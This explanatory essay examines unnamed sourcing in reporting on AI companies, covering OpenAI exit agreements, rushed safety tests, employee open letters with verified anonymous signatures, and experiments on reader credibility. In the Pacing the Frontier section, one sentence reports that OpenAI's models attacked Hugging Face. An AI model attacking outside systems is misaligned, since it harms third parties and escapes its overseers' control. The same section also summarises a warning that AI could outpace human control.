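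The documents also showed how OpenAI had applied the pressure. In two cases, it gave people seven days to sign. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, OpenAI insisted on the deadline by email. Another refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him instead that he wouldn't be able to sell them. That would have made the shares nearly worthless to him, because OpenAI was a private company and its staff could normally sell only at sales it arranged.

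OpenAI backed down within a week of the first story. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company wrote to former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, but not those whose agreements also forbade OpenAI to criticise them. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had still not promised to let its critics take part in share sales.

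Piper relied on public evidence as well as unnamed sources. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo had already said under his own name that he had given up his equity to avoid the agreement. Kokotajlo could speak only about his own case, but the documents, which executives had signed, showed that the practice was standard at the company. Vox published the documents, so sceptical readers did not have to trust Piper or the unnamed sources.

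The reporting also made it easier for others to speak openly. On 24 May Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that he had signed the agreement a little over a year earlier purely to keep his equity. The following month, he signed the letter on the right to warn under his own name.

### OpenAI's shortened safety tests

The Washington Post's July 2024 story on GPT-4o's hurried safety tests, as reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited no such documents. The story is credible because the company's side confirmed most of it. The unnamed representative of the preparedness team agreed that the tests had taken one week. He added that the team had prepared for weeks with practice runs, and that leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version of the model if anything alarming turned up. He said of the process, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's named spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that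 the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been "stressful for our teams".

An admission like this can multiply the odds in the earlier calculation by far more than three, because a company would rarely confirm a false and embarrassing claim about itself. The two sides disagreed only about whether one week was enough. The Post reported that staff had expected the model to pass anyway, so the story was evidence of a rushed process rather than a dangerous product. Several senators still questioned OpenAI about its safety practices soon afterward.

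Held told the Post that OpenAI would allow more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had recently been given only days. The financial site Investing.com, in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributed the newspaper's report to eight people familiar with the matter. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had had six months for GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023. A person who was testing a model at the time of the report called the change "reckless". When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated framework for testing catastrophic risks.

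Fewer days do not always mean worse tests, since testers can automate some of the work. "Reckless" was also an opinion, which the Associated Press would not have accepted from an unnamed source. But the two stories together gave the public some way to check Held's promise, which they could not have done from anything OpenAI had published about its schedule. They are still only two pieces of reporting. The other outlets that carried the second story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), were repeating the Financial Times, so a reader who saw it in more than one place might have wrongly thought that several outlets had confirmed it.

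### Investigations in 2026

The strongest 2026 story from unnamed AI company staff was about a decision OpenAI made months before a mass shooting. On 10 February, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the suspect had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days the previous June. An automated system had flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

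OpenAI confirmed on the record that it had considered telling the police and had banned the account instead. Its spokeswoman said the conversations had not met its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, and local police already knew the suspect from several visits. But there is little doubt about what OpenAI did, so naming the employees who described it would have added almost nothing.

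The New Yorker published a much larger investigation of Altman in April. Ronan Farrow, one of its two reporters, said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The material included memos compiled by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

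A month later Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the company's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. His testimony supports the magazine's account of what he believed and wrote, but it is not independent evidence that Altman lied, because Sutskever also wrote the memos.

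### The Q* letter and the unsigned letter

The best-known doubtful case is from the week in November 2023 when OpenAI fired and rehired Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people familiar with the matter, who described a letter that several researchers had sent to the board shortly before the firing. In it, the researchers warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The two people linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a model that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Some at OpenAI saw it as a step towards AI that matches people at most work. The two people said the letter was one item in a longer list of the board's grievances.

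Reuters disclosed that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers who supposedly wrote it had not replied, and that it could not verify what the model could do. But it described its sources so vaguely that readers could not tell whether either source had read the letter.

Other unnamed people contradicted the story almost at once. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cited one who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. The following week, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking who also denied that it had received one and doubted that anyone had written it. Readers could not settle the dispute by counting sources, because the person who spoke to The Verge might have been one of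 the two who spoke to The Messenger, and Reuters' two sources might both have heard about the letter from the same colleague.

The best evidence on why the board acted came later, and on the record. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a podcast in May 2024 that the board had acted because of years of dishonesty, not because a technical advance had frightened it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson and Lopatto, reports that she testified to much the same in the Musk trial in 2026, attributing the firing to a "pattern of behavior" and not to any single act. The letter, if there was one, therefore probably had little to do with the firing. Toner's explanation does not settle whether researchers wrote it, but readers could at least have known that it existed if Reuters had obtained a copy.

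The unsigned letter from "Concerned Former OpenAI Employees", which Musk shared that same week, is even weaker, because no journalist is known to have identified who wrote it. The Associated Press forbids its reporters to quote social media posts when they do not know who posted them, and the same reasoning applies here.

Sutskever's testimony makes the letter's accusations of deceit look more plausible than they did in 2023, but it isn't evidence that former employees wrote the letter. The board had already announced that Altman was "not consistently candid", so a hoaxer would have known what to accuse him of.

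### Grudges and planted stories

Critics object that unnamed sourcing lets people attack their enemies without facing consequences, and this certainly happens. In *Romenesko Letters*, the journalism professor Adam Penenberg pointed to a column in which The Washington Post's ombudsman used unnamed colleagues' views to help discredit a former Post reporter. A ban on unnamed opinion would stop most such attacks, but a source with a grudge could still select true facts and leave out the ones that help the other side.

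If such a source would accuse Altman of lying whether or not he had lied, the accusation multiplies the odds in the earlier calculation by one, so it is worthless by itself. Sutskever and Amodei later founded companies that compete with OpenAI, so readers have reason to discount their general judgments of Altman. A document such as the exit agreement does not need the same discount, because Kwon's signature is on it whatever the leaker's motives were.

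Named sources can have grudges too, and Hetzner noted that readers could dismiss Toner's remarks as sour grapes. But readers knew that Toner had lost a fight with Altman and could take that into account. When a source is unnamed, readers depend on the reporter to mention a motive, and the Associated Press requires this only when the motive is relevant.

A company can also use anonymity to plant a story. Governments do this routinely. Purvis describes how the White House in 2014 criticised an article for its unnamed sources while inviting reporters to a telephone briefing with unnamed officials. Associated Press reporters must object "vigorously" to group briefings on background. They also may not write that someone declined to comment if the story already quotes that person anonymously. Doing so would let a company appear silent while giving its version.

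In AI reporting, a planted story might not look favourable to the company. Sceptics who took Coxon's warning for an advertisement could say the same of the Q* story, or of the Axios report on unreleased models, which appeared soon after Anthropic sold shares to the public. But it is hard to believe the companies planted the whole Axios report. Its sources accused executives of being out of touch with the dangers, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models, which would threaten their income. One or two of the two dozen sources might still have had a manager's approval to speak, and readers cannot tell.

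Reporters can reduce this problem by making clear whether a source has the company's permission to talk. The phrase "not authorized to speak" helps with this, though Corbett disliked it as a reason for anonymity. It also helped that the Post described the man who defended the GPT-4o tests as a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team. If the paper had called him "a person familiar with the testing", he would have looked like a fourth worried insider who disagreed with the other three.

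## Signed letters, verified anonymous signatures and going public in stages

Few employees will resign in public, as Coxon did, or risk a private conversation with a reporter. People who favour combined forms think employees have many options between the two. An employee can sign a letter alongside named colleagues, let the organisers confirm where they work without publishing their name, or give a newspaper documents first and their name later. Supporters say these forms keep much of the credibility of a named source at much less risk. That is largely true of general warnings, but a long list of signatures adds much less credibility to a specific allegation.

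### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter of 4 June 2024, had 13 signers. Axios reported that about half were named, and the exact numbers are in the letter.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Working at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Working at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** |

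No one working at OpenAI at the time signed the letter by name. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signer then employed at either company, and most of the letter's publicity concerned OpenAI.

The named and anonymous signers made up for each other's weaknesses. An Associated Press report in Newsday quoted two of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, so reporters had people to question. But Ziegler, who said he had not been afraid to speak up internally at OpenAI, had left in 2021 and could not describe from experience what the company was like three years later. The four anonymous employees could, and their signatures made it harder to dismiss the letter as the complaints of people who had left. Three eminent AI researchers from outside the companies, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also endorsed it.

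The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people had already earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
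4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the boldest, but the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it before going public. In effect, they asked companies to protect disclosure in stages.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to its hotline and to a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. In the reply as Axios and Newsday printed it, OpenAI accepted none of the four principles, although it had dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers the month before. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

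The technology newsletter Platformer complained that the signers had disclosed very little. Its *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in The New York Times's accompanying interview with Kokotajlo, which was that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer thought people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions.

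This is a fair description of the letter. Platformer also acknowledged the signers' excuse that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. OpenAI's retreat over its exit papers had freed most former employees to criticise the company, but not to publish its secrets. The signers were demanding the right to disclose information, so they could hardly disclose it in the letter. The letter could show that 13 people wanted that right and that four of them still worked at OpenAI, and the missing names did little to weaken that evidence.

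### How organisers check a signature they do not publish

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and employees of both companies began signing a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", that urged their leaders to refuse too.

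The open letter's organisers let people sign anonymously but verified every signature, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). On the evening of 26 February the letter had just over 200 signatures, at least 160 of them from Google. It had more than 450 when Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Engadget reported that about half the signers had given their names and that all were verified current employees. The letter had nearly 900 signatures by March, when Fortune (2026) reported that employees of rival companies had also signed a court brief backing Anthropic.

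Methods of verification vary. A check that uses work email addresses goes roughly like this:

1. An employee sends the organisers a name, an employer and a work email address, and asks them to withhold the name.
2. The organisers send a link to that address. By opening it, the employee shows that they can read mail at the company.
3. The organisers look for duplicates and may compare the name with a public staff profile, since contractors can have company addresses too.
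4. They publish an entry such as "Anonymous, OpenAI" and add one to the total.
5. They delete the record that connects the entry to the person, or store it securely.

The second step could expose signers, because the employer runs the mail system and may be able to see who received a message from the organisers. A careful organiser therefore offers another way to verify, such as showing a staff badge or having a colleague who has already signed vouch for the newcomer. Deleting the record in the last step protects signers from leaks and lawsuits, but then the organisers can't prove the signatures were real if somebody later accuses them of inventing some.

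Organisers can also fail to verify signatures properly. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development, its early list included people who had never signed, among them Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. LeCun could object publicly because the list named him, but nobody could do the same for a false entry that read "Anonymous, Google".

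A few fake signatures matter less on a longer list. Ten fakes among the Pentagon letter's 900 signatures would hardly change what it showed about opinion at Google and OpenAI. If one of the four anonymous OpenAI employees on the Right to Warn letter had been fake, the letter would have lost a quarter of its evidence from inside the company.

Even a perfect check by these organisers would establish only that a signatory works at the company, whereas an editor at a good newspaper also wants to know whether a source was in a position to see what they describe. Proof of employment is enough when the letter expresses an opinion, because the signature is meant to record the opinion of an ordinary employee. If a letter alleged that OpenAI had skipped a safety test, 500 verified signatures from people who had never seen the test would be weaker evidence than one from the person who ran it.

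### Why employees wait for one another

The signers of the Pentagon letter accused the government of playing on each company's fear that its rival would agree first. They argued that this could work only while "none of us know where the others stand". Individual employees have a similar problem, because each is safer if others sign too.

Suppose a company tries to frighten its staff by punishing two randomly chosen signers of a critical letter. Each signer's risk is one in five if ten people signed, but one in 500 if a thousand did. Real companies would not pick at random, and might go after the organisers or whoever signed first, which gives everyone a reason to let others go first.

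Suppose ten employees all agree with a letter, but each will sign by name only after enough colleagues have signed. Seven of them each need a different number of other signatures, from three to nine, and the remaining three would each want to see five. Nobody will sign first, so the list stays empty, and each of the ten may well conclude that nobody else agrees.

Then the organisers start accepting verified anonymous signatures. The last three employees are willing to sign that way immediately, and the organisers publish the count.

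| Signatures on the list | Who signs next | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Three employees, anonymously | 3 |
| 3 | The employee who needs three others | 4 |
| 4 | The employee who needs four others | 5 |
| 5 | Those who need five, six, seven and eight others, one after another | 9 |
| 9 | The employee who needs nine others | 10 |

All ten have now signed, seven by name and the first three anonymously. Those three can each see nine other signatures, so they can add their names too if they wish. The anonymous option got the stalled list moving again without changing anyone's opinion.

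This works only if colleagues trust the count. If they discount each anonymous signature by half because they suspect some are fake, the first three count as one and a half, and nobody else signs. Verifying signatures therefore matters at least as much to other employees as to the public.

A small change can also alter the result. If the employee who needs four other signatures had needed five, the list would have stopped at four. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, who published a general model of this kind in 1978, concluded that two groups with nearly identical views can behave very differently. A short list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that few employees agree with a letter.

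The Pentagon letter grew from about 200 signatures to nearly 900 in under two weeks, which fits this explanation. But more employees were also learning about the letter from news coverage, which could have produced the same growth even if none of them cared how many others had signed.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest letter by AI company staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,171 signatures by the next day, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 on 2 August. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, considered the signers' names the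 main news.

The letter warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

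Employees could sign anonymously. A copy of the launch-day list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, shows 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Just under a quarter were anonymous, compared with about half for the Pentagon letter. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) described the 1,273 people on the list by 30 July as "verified signatories". An OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred the pseudonym, so they evidently knew the identity of at least one person whose real name they left out.

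Each anonymous entry gives the signer's employer, so signers at large companies are harder to identify than those at small ones. "Anonymous, Google" could be any of a very large number of people. But the list also has an anonymous signer at Imbue and another at humans&, both small start-ups, where a manager would have far fewer people to consider.

Most signers probably took little risk, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many of the anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, so fear of their managers can't fully explain why they withheld their names. Some may have worried about a future employer or online harassment, or disliked publicity.

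The companies' support also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, and a few may have felt they ought to. The letter is good evidence that leaders of these companies worry about the pace of AI, but weaker evidence of how many employees would sign something their managers opposed.

It also doesn't measure what most staff think. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post on the letter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers on launch day by the number of employees on LinkedIn. By his estimates, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, not heard about it or been waiting for others to sign. Mowshowitz noted that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed, and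 suspected that the organisers had focused on them.

Several signers thought the main benefit was letting everyone see how many people agreed. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people share a belief and know that the others share it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once staff in China and the United States can all see that the others also want to slow down. Their reasoning is the same as in the example of the ten employees, but here companies and countries are waiting for one another.

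Anonymous signatures contribute to this only if readers count them. A company can easily dismiss a list whose signers are all anonymous. In late 2025 more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees warned their chief executive that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025). Reporters had no named signers to call. On a mixed list, the named signers lend some credibility to the anonymous ones. When the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* in a statement (Gottheimer, 2026), he cited "more than 1,300 employees" and did not separate the anonymous ones from the rest.

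### What a thousand people can agree on

A letter usually needs mild wording to attract many signatures. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, explained how it was worded to be easy to sign. It asked for preparation rather than action, and it used the word "pacing", which sounds less drastic than a pause or a shutdown. It also avoided spelling out how bad the danger might be. People who thought a slowdown was premature could therefore sign alongside people who thought it was overdue.

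Nate Soares, who thinks that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, called the letter's wording "softpedaling" in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide. He also found the phrase "emerging risks" ambiguous, since one reader could take it to mean hacking and another the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice.

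The signers' comments show that people with very different views accepted the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, believing a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

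Readers who saw only a headline could easily miss all this. ABC7 ran a CNN report titled *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some employees did want AI development to slow down, but the letter they had signed asked only for the ability to slow it.

Coxon was also on the list, as one of 533 signers from Anthropic on launch day. He resigned six weeks later. In July he asked the government to help develop tools for pacing AI. In September he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives and suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. His views may have hardened in between, but he also no longer needed wording that a thousand colleagues could accept.

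The letter could not have included Coxon's accusation. Amodei could sign a text that blamed competitive pressure for the race, but he was very unlikely to sign one that called Anthropic irresponsible. The letter's milder wording allowed it to attract signatures from people who run AI companies and a public endorsement from two of those companies. Coxon's accusation reached a far larger audience and drew replies from Hubinger and Marks that were blunter than anything in the letter. A letter like this suits an employee who wants to show that a worry is widespread, but it is a poor way to accuse an employer of something, because the people best placed to confirm the accusation may also be the ones it embarrasses.

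In 2024, Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* raised the question of whether such letters were bringing diminishing returns. *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that another letter can still attract attention if different people sign it. The signers in 2024 were thirteen employees, most of them former, who asked for the right to warn people, and two years later the chief scientists were giving the warning.

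### Frances Haugen's two stages

Sources who go public in stages change the terms on which they speak over time. The best-known example is from social media: Frances Haugen of Facebook. Platformer describes her as one result of a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards and then lose interest in their work, and some of those people eventually speak out.

Haugen was a product manager who had worked on Facebook's efforts against political misinformation. She left in the spring of 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to The Wall Street Journal. On 13 September, the newspaper began publishing stories based on the documents without naming her. One story reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that the company's Instagram app made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

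The documents had consequences before the public knew where they came from. On 27 September Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and three days later one of its executives had to answer senators' questions about the research. Facebook argued that the Journal had misrepresented the findings, but it could not easily deny that the research existed, and it had no named accuser to discredit.

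Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. In this second stage, she could now explain the documents, answer questions about them and give her opinion that they showed Facebook repeatedly putting its profits ahead of people's safety. Like Coxon's opinion, hers carried more weight with a name attached.

Facebook then questioned Haugen's experience, as critics later questioned Coxon's. It said that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. These points gave people a reason to discount her opinion of how Facebook's leaders thought, but they had no bearing on what the researchers had found about teenage girls, which readers had known for three weeks. Coxon had published no documents, so critics who questioned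 how long he had been at Anthropic could cast doubt on much of what he had said about the company.

The order of the stages therefore matters, at least for a source who has documents. The first stage establishes facts that don't depend on the source's reputation, and in the second, the source can interpret them publicly. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about security have completed only the first stage. If they gave their names, others could ask them what happened next.

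Haugen had left Facebook before the first story appeared, so the company could no longer fire her. An employee who stays in the job during the anonymous first stage takes a bigger risk in that respect. They may lose control of the second stage, because the employer could identify them and act before they are ready to speak publicly.

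## Do readers believe unnamed sources less?

Readers probably believe a story slightly less when its source is unnamed, and the effect is probably larger when the story makes allegations about a person or has no named sources at all. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, usually by giving some people a news story with a named source and others the same story without the name, and asking both groups how much they believe it. Some found that readers believed the unnamed version less, while others found hardly any difference. For three weeks in 2021, people read about Facebook's research on teenage girls without knowing that Frances Haugen had leaked it. If a missing name lowers trust, they would have doubted those stories more than if she had been named.

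### What people say about unnamed sources

Pew Research Center's *Most Americans see a place for anonymous sources in news stories* (2020) reports a survey of 10,300 American adults. Of these, 82% thought journalists may use unnamed sources at least sometimes, but most of that group would allow it only in special cases.

| When may journalists use unnamed sources? | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Always | 15% |
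| Only in special cases | 67% |
| Never | 18% |

Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say never (29% against 8%).

Pew also asked how much an unnamed source influences whether people find a story credible. About two-thirds (68%) said it had at least some influence, and 21% said it had a great deal. Pew did not ask whether the source made the story more or less credible, so these figures may include readers who trust a story more because "a person who attended the meeting" described it.

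Researchers at the University of Connecticut found more skepticism in 2005, according to American Journalism Review's *A Source of Encouragement*. In their results, 89% of the public and 74% of journalists thought one should question the accuracy of a story that relies on an unnamed source. But people can question a story and still believe it, so the share who would reject a story like the one about OpenAI's security might be far lower than 89%.

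Some of the suspicion comes from a misunderstanding of how journalists use anonymous sources. The American Press Institute described a 2018 survey in which 58% of the Americans surveyed correctly answered that journalists know who the source is and check the information, but leave out the name. Another 17% thought that journalists confirm information from people whose identities they don't know, 12% thought that they publish it without checking it, and 13% did not know.

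Almost three in ten Americans believed that reporters do not know who their sources are. Someone who believes this would see little difference between the OpenAI security story and the unsigned letter that Elon Musk shared in 2023. Newspapers could correct the mistake by saying in the story that the reporter knows who the source is.

### Experiments that remove the name

In a typical experiment on unnamed sources, researchers randomly assign people to read a story with either a named or an unnamed source. The two groups should therefore be similar, so if those who read the unnamed version believe the story less, the missing name is the likely reason.

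Early results were mixed, according to Matthews's review in *Source Attribution and Perceptual Effects*. Culbertson and Somerick found in 1977 that identifying the source did not change how accurate or truthful readers thought an article was. Fedler and Counts found in 1981 that attribution did matter, depending on the type of story. In 1984 Hale found that readers considered three versions of a newspaper story equally believable, though each identified its sources to a different degree.

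*Impact Of Unnamed Sources On Credibility Not Certain* (Smith, 2007) used a whistle-blowing story, which is closer to the AI cases. Respondents gave the named and unnamed versions similar credibility ratings, although editors had long argued that unnamed sources damage credibility. According to Duffy (2014), a historian of journalists' rules on anonymity, Smith also found that readers considered stories with personal allegations less credible when they relied on unnamed sources.

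Two years later, Sternadori and Thorson reached a bleaker conclusion in *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Anonymity and believability*, a journalism case study, says their finding confirmed research from the late 1970s and early 1990s. The studies Matthews reviews had less consistent results.

Pjesivac and Rui (2014) ran a larger experiment with 620 people in the United States and China, which they chose because they assumed that journalists in the two countries work to different standards. In both countries, readers found stories with only anonymous sources less credible than stories with identified ones. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from American arguments about the press.

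In a 2019 study, Duncan, Culver and colleagues varied whether a political story named its source, whether it quoted the source directly, and how the source was politically connected to the story. Each had little or no effect on credibility by itself, but together they changed it noticeably.

Suppose that naming a source raises readers' ratings by half a point when the story quotes the source directly and lowers them by half a point when it paraphrases. Across equal numbers of both kinds of story, the average effect is zero. A study that reports only the average could therefore show no effect even though naming the source helped in some stories and hurt in others.

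Outside journalism, *The anonymity effect* reports that people generally found anonymous sources on health websites as credible as identified ones, as predicted, despite warnings from health organisations. People looking for medical advice may have other reasons to trust a stranger, so this is weak evidence about how readers judge leaks from companies.

### How large the penalty is

Experimenters use different rating scales, so a penalty of "0.11 points" means little by itself. They can make their results comparable by dividing the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how much readers' ratings vary.

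Matthews published the figures needed for this calculation. In that experiment, 147 British students read a story about a police raid in London and an alleged security threat. Three versions attributed the key information to unnamed sources, described as security sources in one, government sources in another and police sources in the third. A fourth version gave no source and used phrases such as "it is believed". The students rated how believable the story was, from 1 to 5.

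| Source of the key information | Average rating | Standard deviation | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.97 | 0.885 | 38 |
| Unnamed security sources | 2.86 | 0.882 | 37 |
| Unnamed government sources | 3.06 | 0.873 | 35 |
| Unnamed police sources | 3.00 | 0.816 | 37 |

The conversion for the first two versions takes three steps:

1. Subtract one average from the other: 2.97 − 2.86 = 0.11 points.
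2. Find the typical standard deviation in the two groups, which is about 0.88.
3. Divide the first number by the second: 0.11 ÷ 0.88 = 0.125, or an eighth of a standard deviation.

This difference is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve and we picked one reader at random from each group, the reader whose version cited no source would find the story more believable about 54 times in 100. With no difference between the groups, that would happen 50 times in 100.

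Matthews compared unnamed sources with no source, so this difference doesn't measure the penalty for removing a name. It could also easily be due to chance. The groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be anything from a penalty of nearly 0.6 standard deviations for citing security sources to an advantage of about 0.3. When the students rated the story's accuracy instead, they rated the version with security sources higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.61. Matthews found no statistically significant difference among the four versions on either measure.

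The weight a finding of "no difference" deserves also depends on sample size. With 37 readers per version, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.65 standard deviations or more. The same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would require nearly 400 readers per version. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998), a review of experiments on citing sources in persuasive messages, likewise criticizes traditional research summaries for focusing on whether each result was statistically significant, which depends partly on how many people took part.

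A small study could therefore miss a modest penalty. Pjesivac and Rui, with 620 readers, were more likely to detect one. If they divided those readers evenly between two versions, a difference had to be at least about 0.16 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The penalty they measured was probably at least that large, and it could have been much larger.

Readers' general trust in the news seems to matter far more than the kind of source. In Matthews' data, the version of the story accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how believable the students found it. Their trust in broadcast and online news, which Matthews measured beforehand, accounted for about 17%. Trust may not have caused all of that, since trusting people may give higher ratings to everything. But a reader who distrusts the press would probably doubt the OpenAI security story even if it had named the two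 employees.

### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is the kind of claim the source makes. Smith's results suggest that readers tolerate an unnamed whistle-blower more readily than an unnamed person making allegations about someone else. Readers may understand why an employee reporting wrongdoing needs protection, but may suspect a grudge when the story is about somebody's character. If so, they would believe unnamed sources more readily about OpenAI's shortened safety tests than about Sam Altman's honesty. The New Yorker's investigation of Altman would then have needed its named sources and documents more than The Washington Post's story on the tests did.

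The experiments also differed in how much sourcing they removed. Pjesivac and Rui tested stories in which every source was anonymous. All of Matthews' versions included comments from a deputy police commissioner and local residents, which may have reassured readers regardless of what the story said about the security threat. Most stories about AI companies also mix named and unnamed sources. The Post's story quoted a named OpenAI spokesperson as well as unnamed insiders. Reuters' report on the Q* letter relied much more heavily on two unnamed people, so it is closer to the stories that readers rated lower.

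Unnamed sources also differ in how much readers learn about them. J. B. Adams compared the credibility of 20 kinds of unnamed source in 1962, and Riffe compared 18 in 1980. Most later experiments tested whether naming a source helps instead. Matthews expected readers to find unnamed police sources more credible than unnamed government ones because the public trusts the police more. Government sources scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The students in the study may not have cared which institution the source belonged to. A description that shows how the source knows, such as "an engineer who ran the test", might still help, but Matthews did not test one.

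Explaining why a source is unnamed should also help, and readers want that explanation. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) cites a survey in which news consumers recognised many good reasons for withholding a name but worried that news organisations don't give the reason. Readers surveyed by Poynter (2005) suggested that newspapers should always give the reason unless it would identify the source. The 67% of Americans who accept unnamed sources only in special cases presumably also want to know why a case qualifies.

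But readers who want an explanation may not believe the story more when they get one. *Trust and Journalistic Transparency Online* (Koliska, 2022) tested various ways for journalists to be open about their work, and the first of its two experiments suggested that current forms of transparency may not increase trust.

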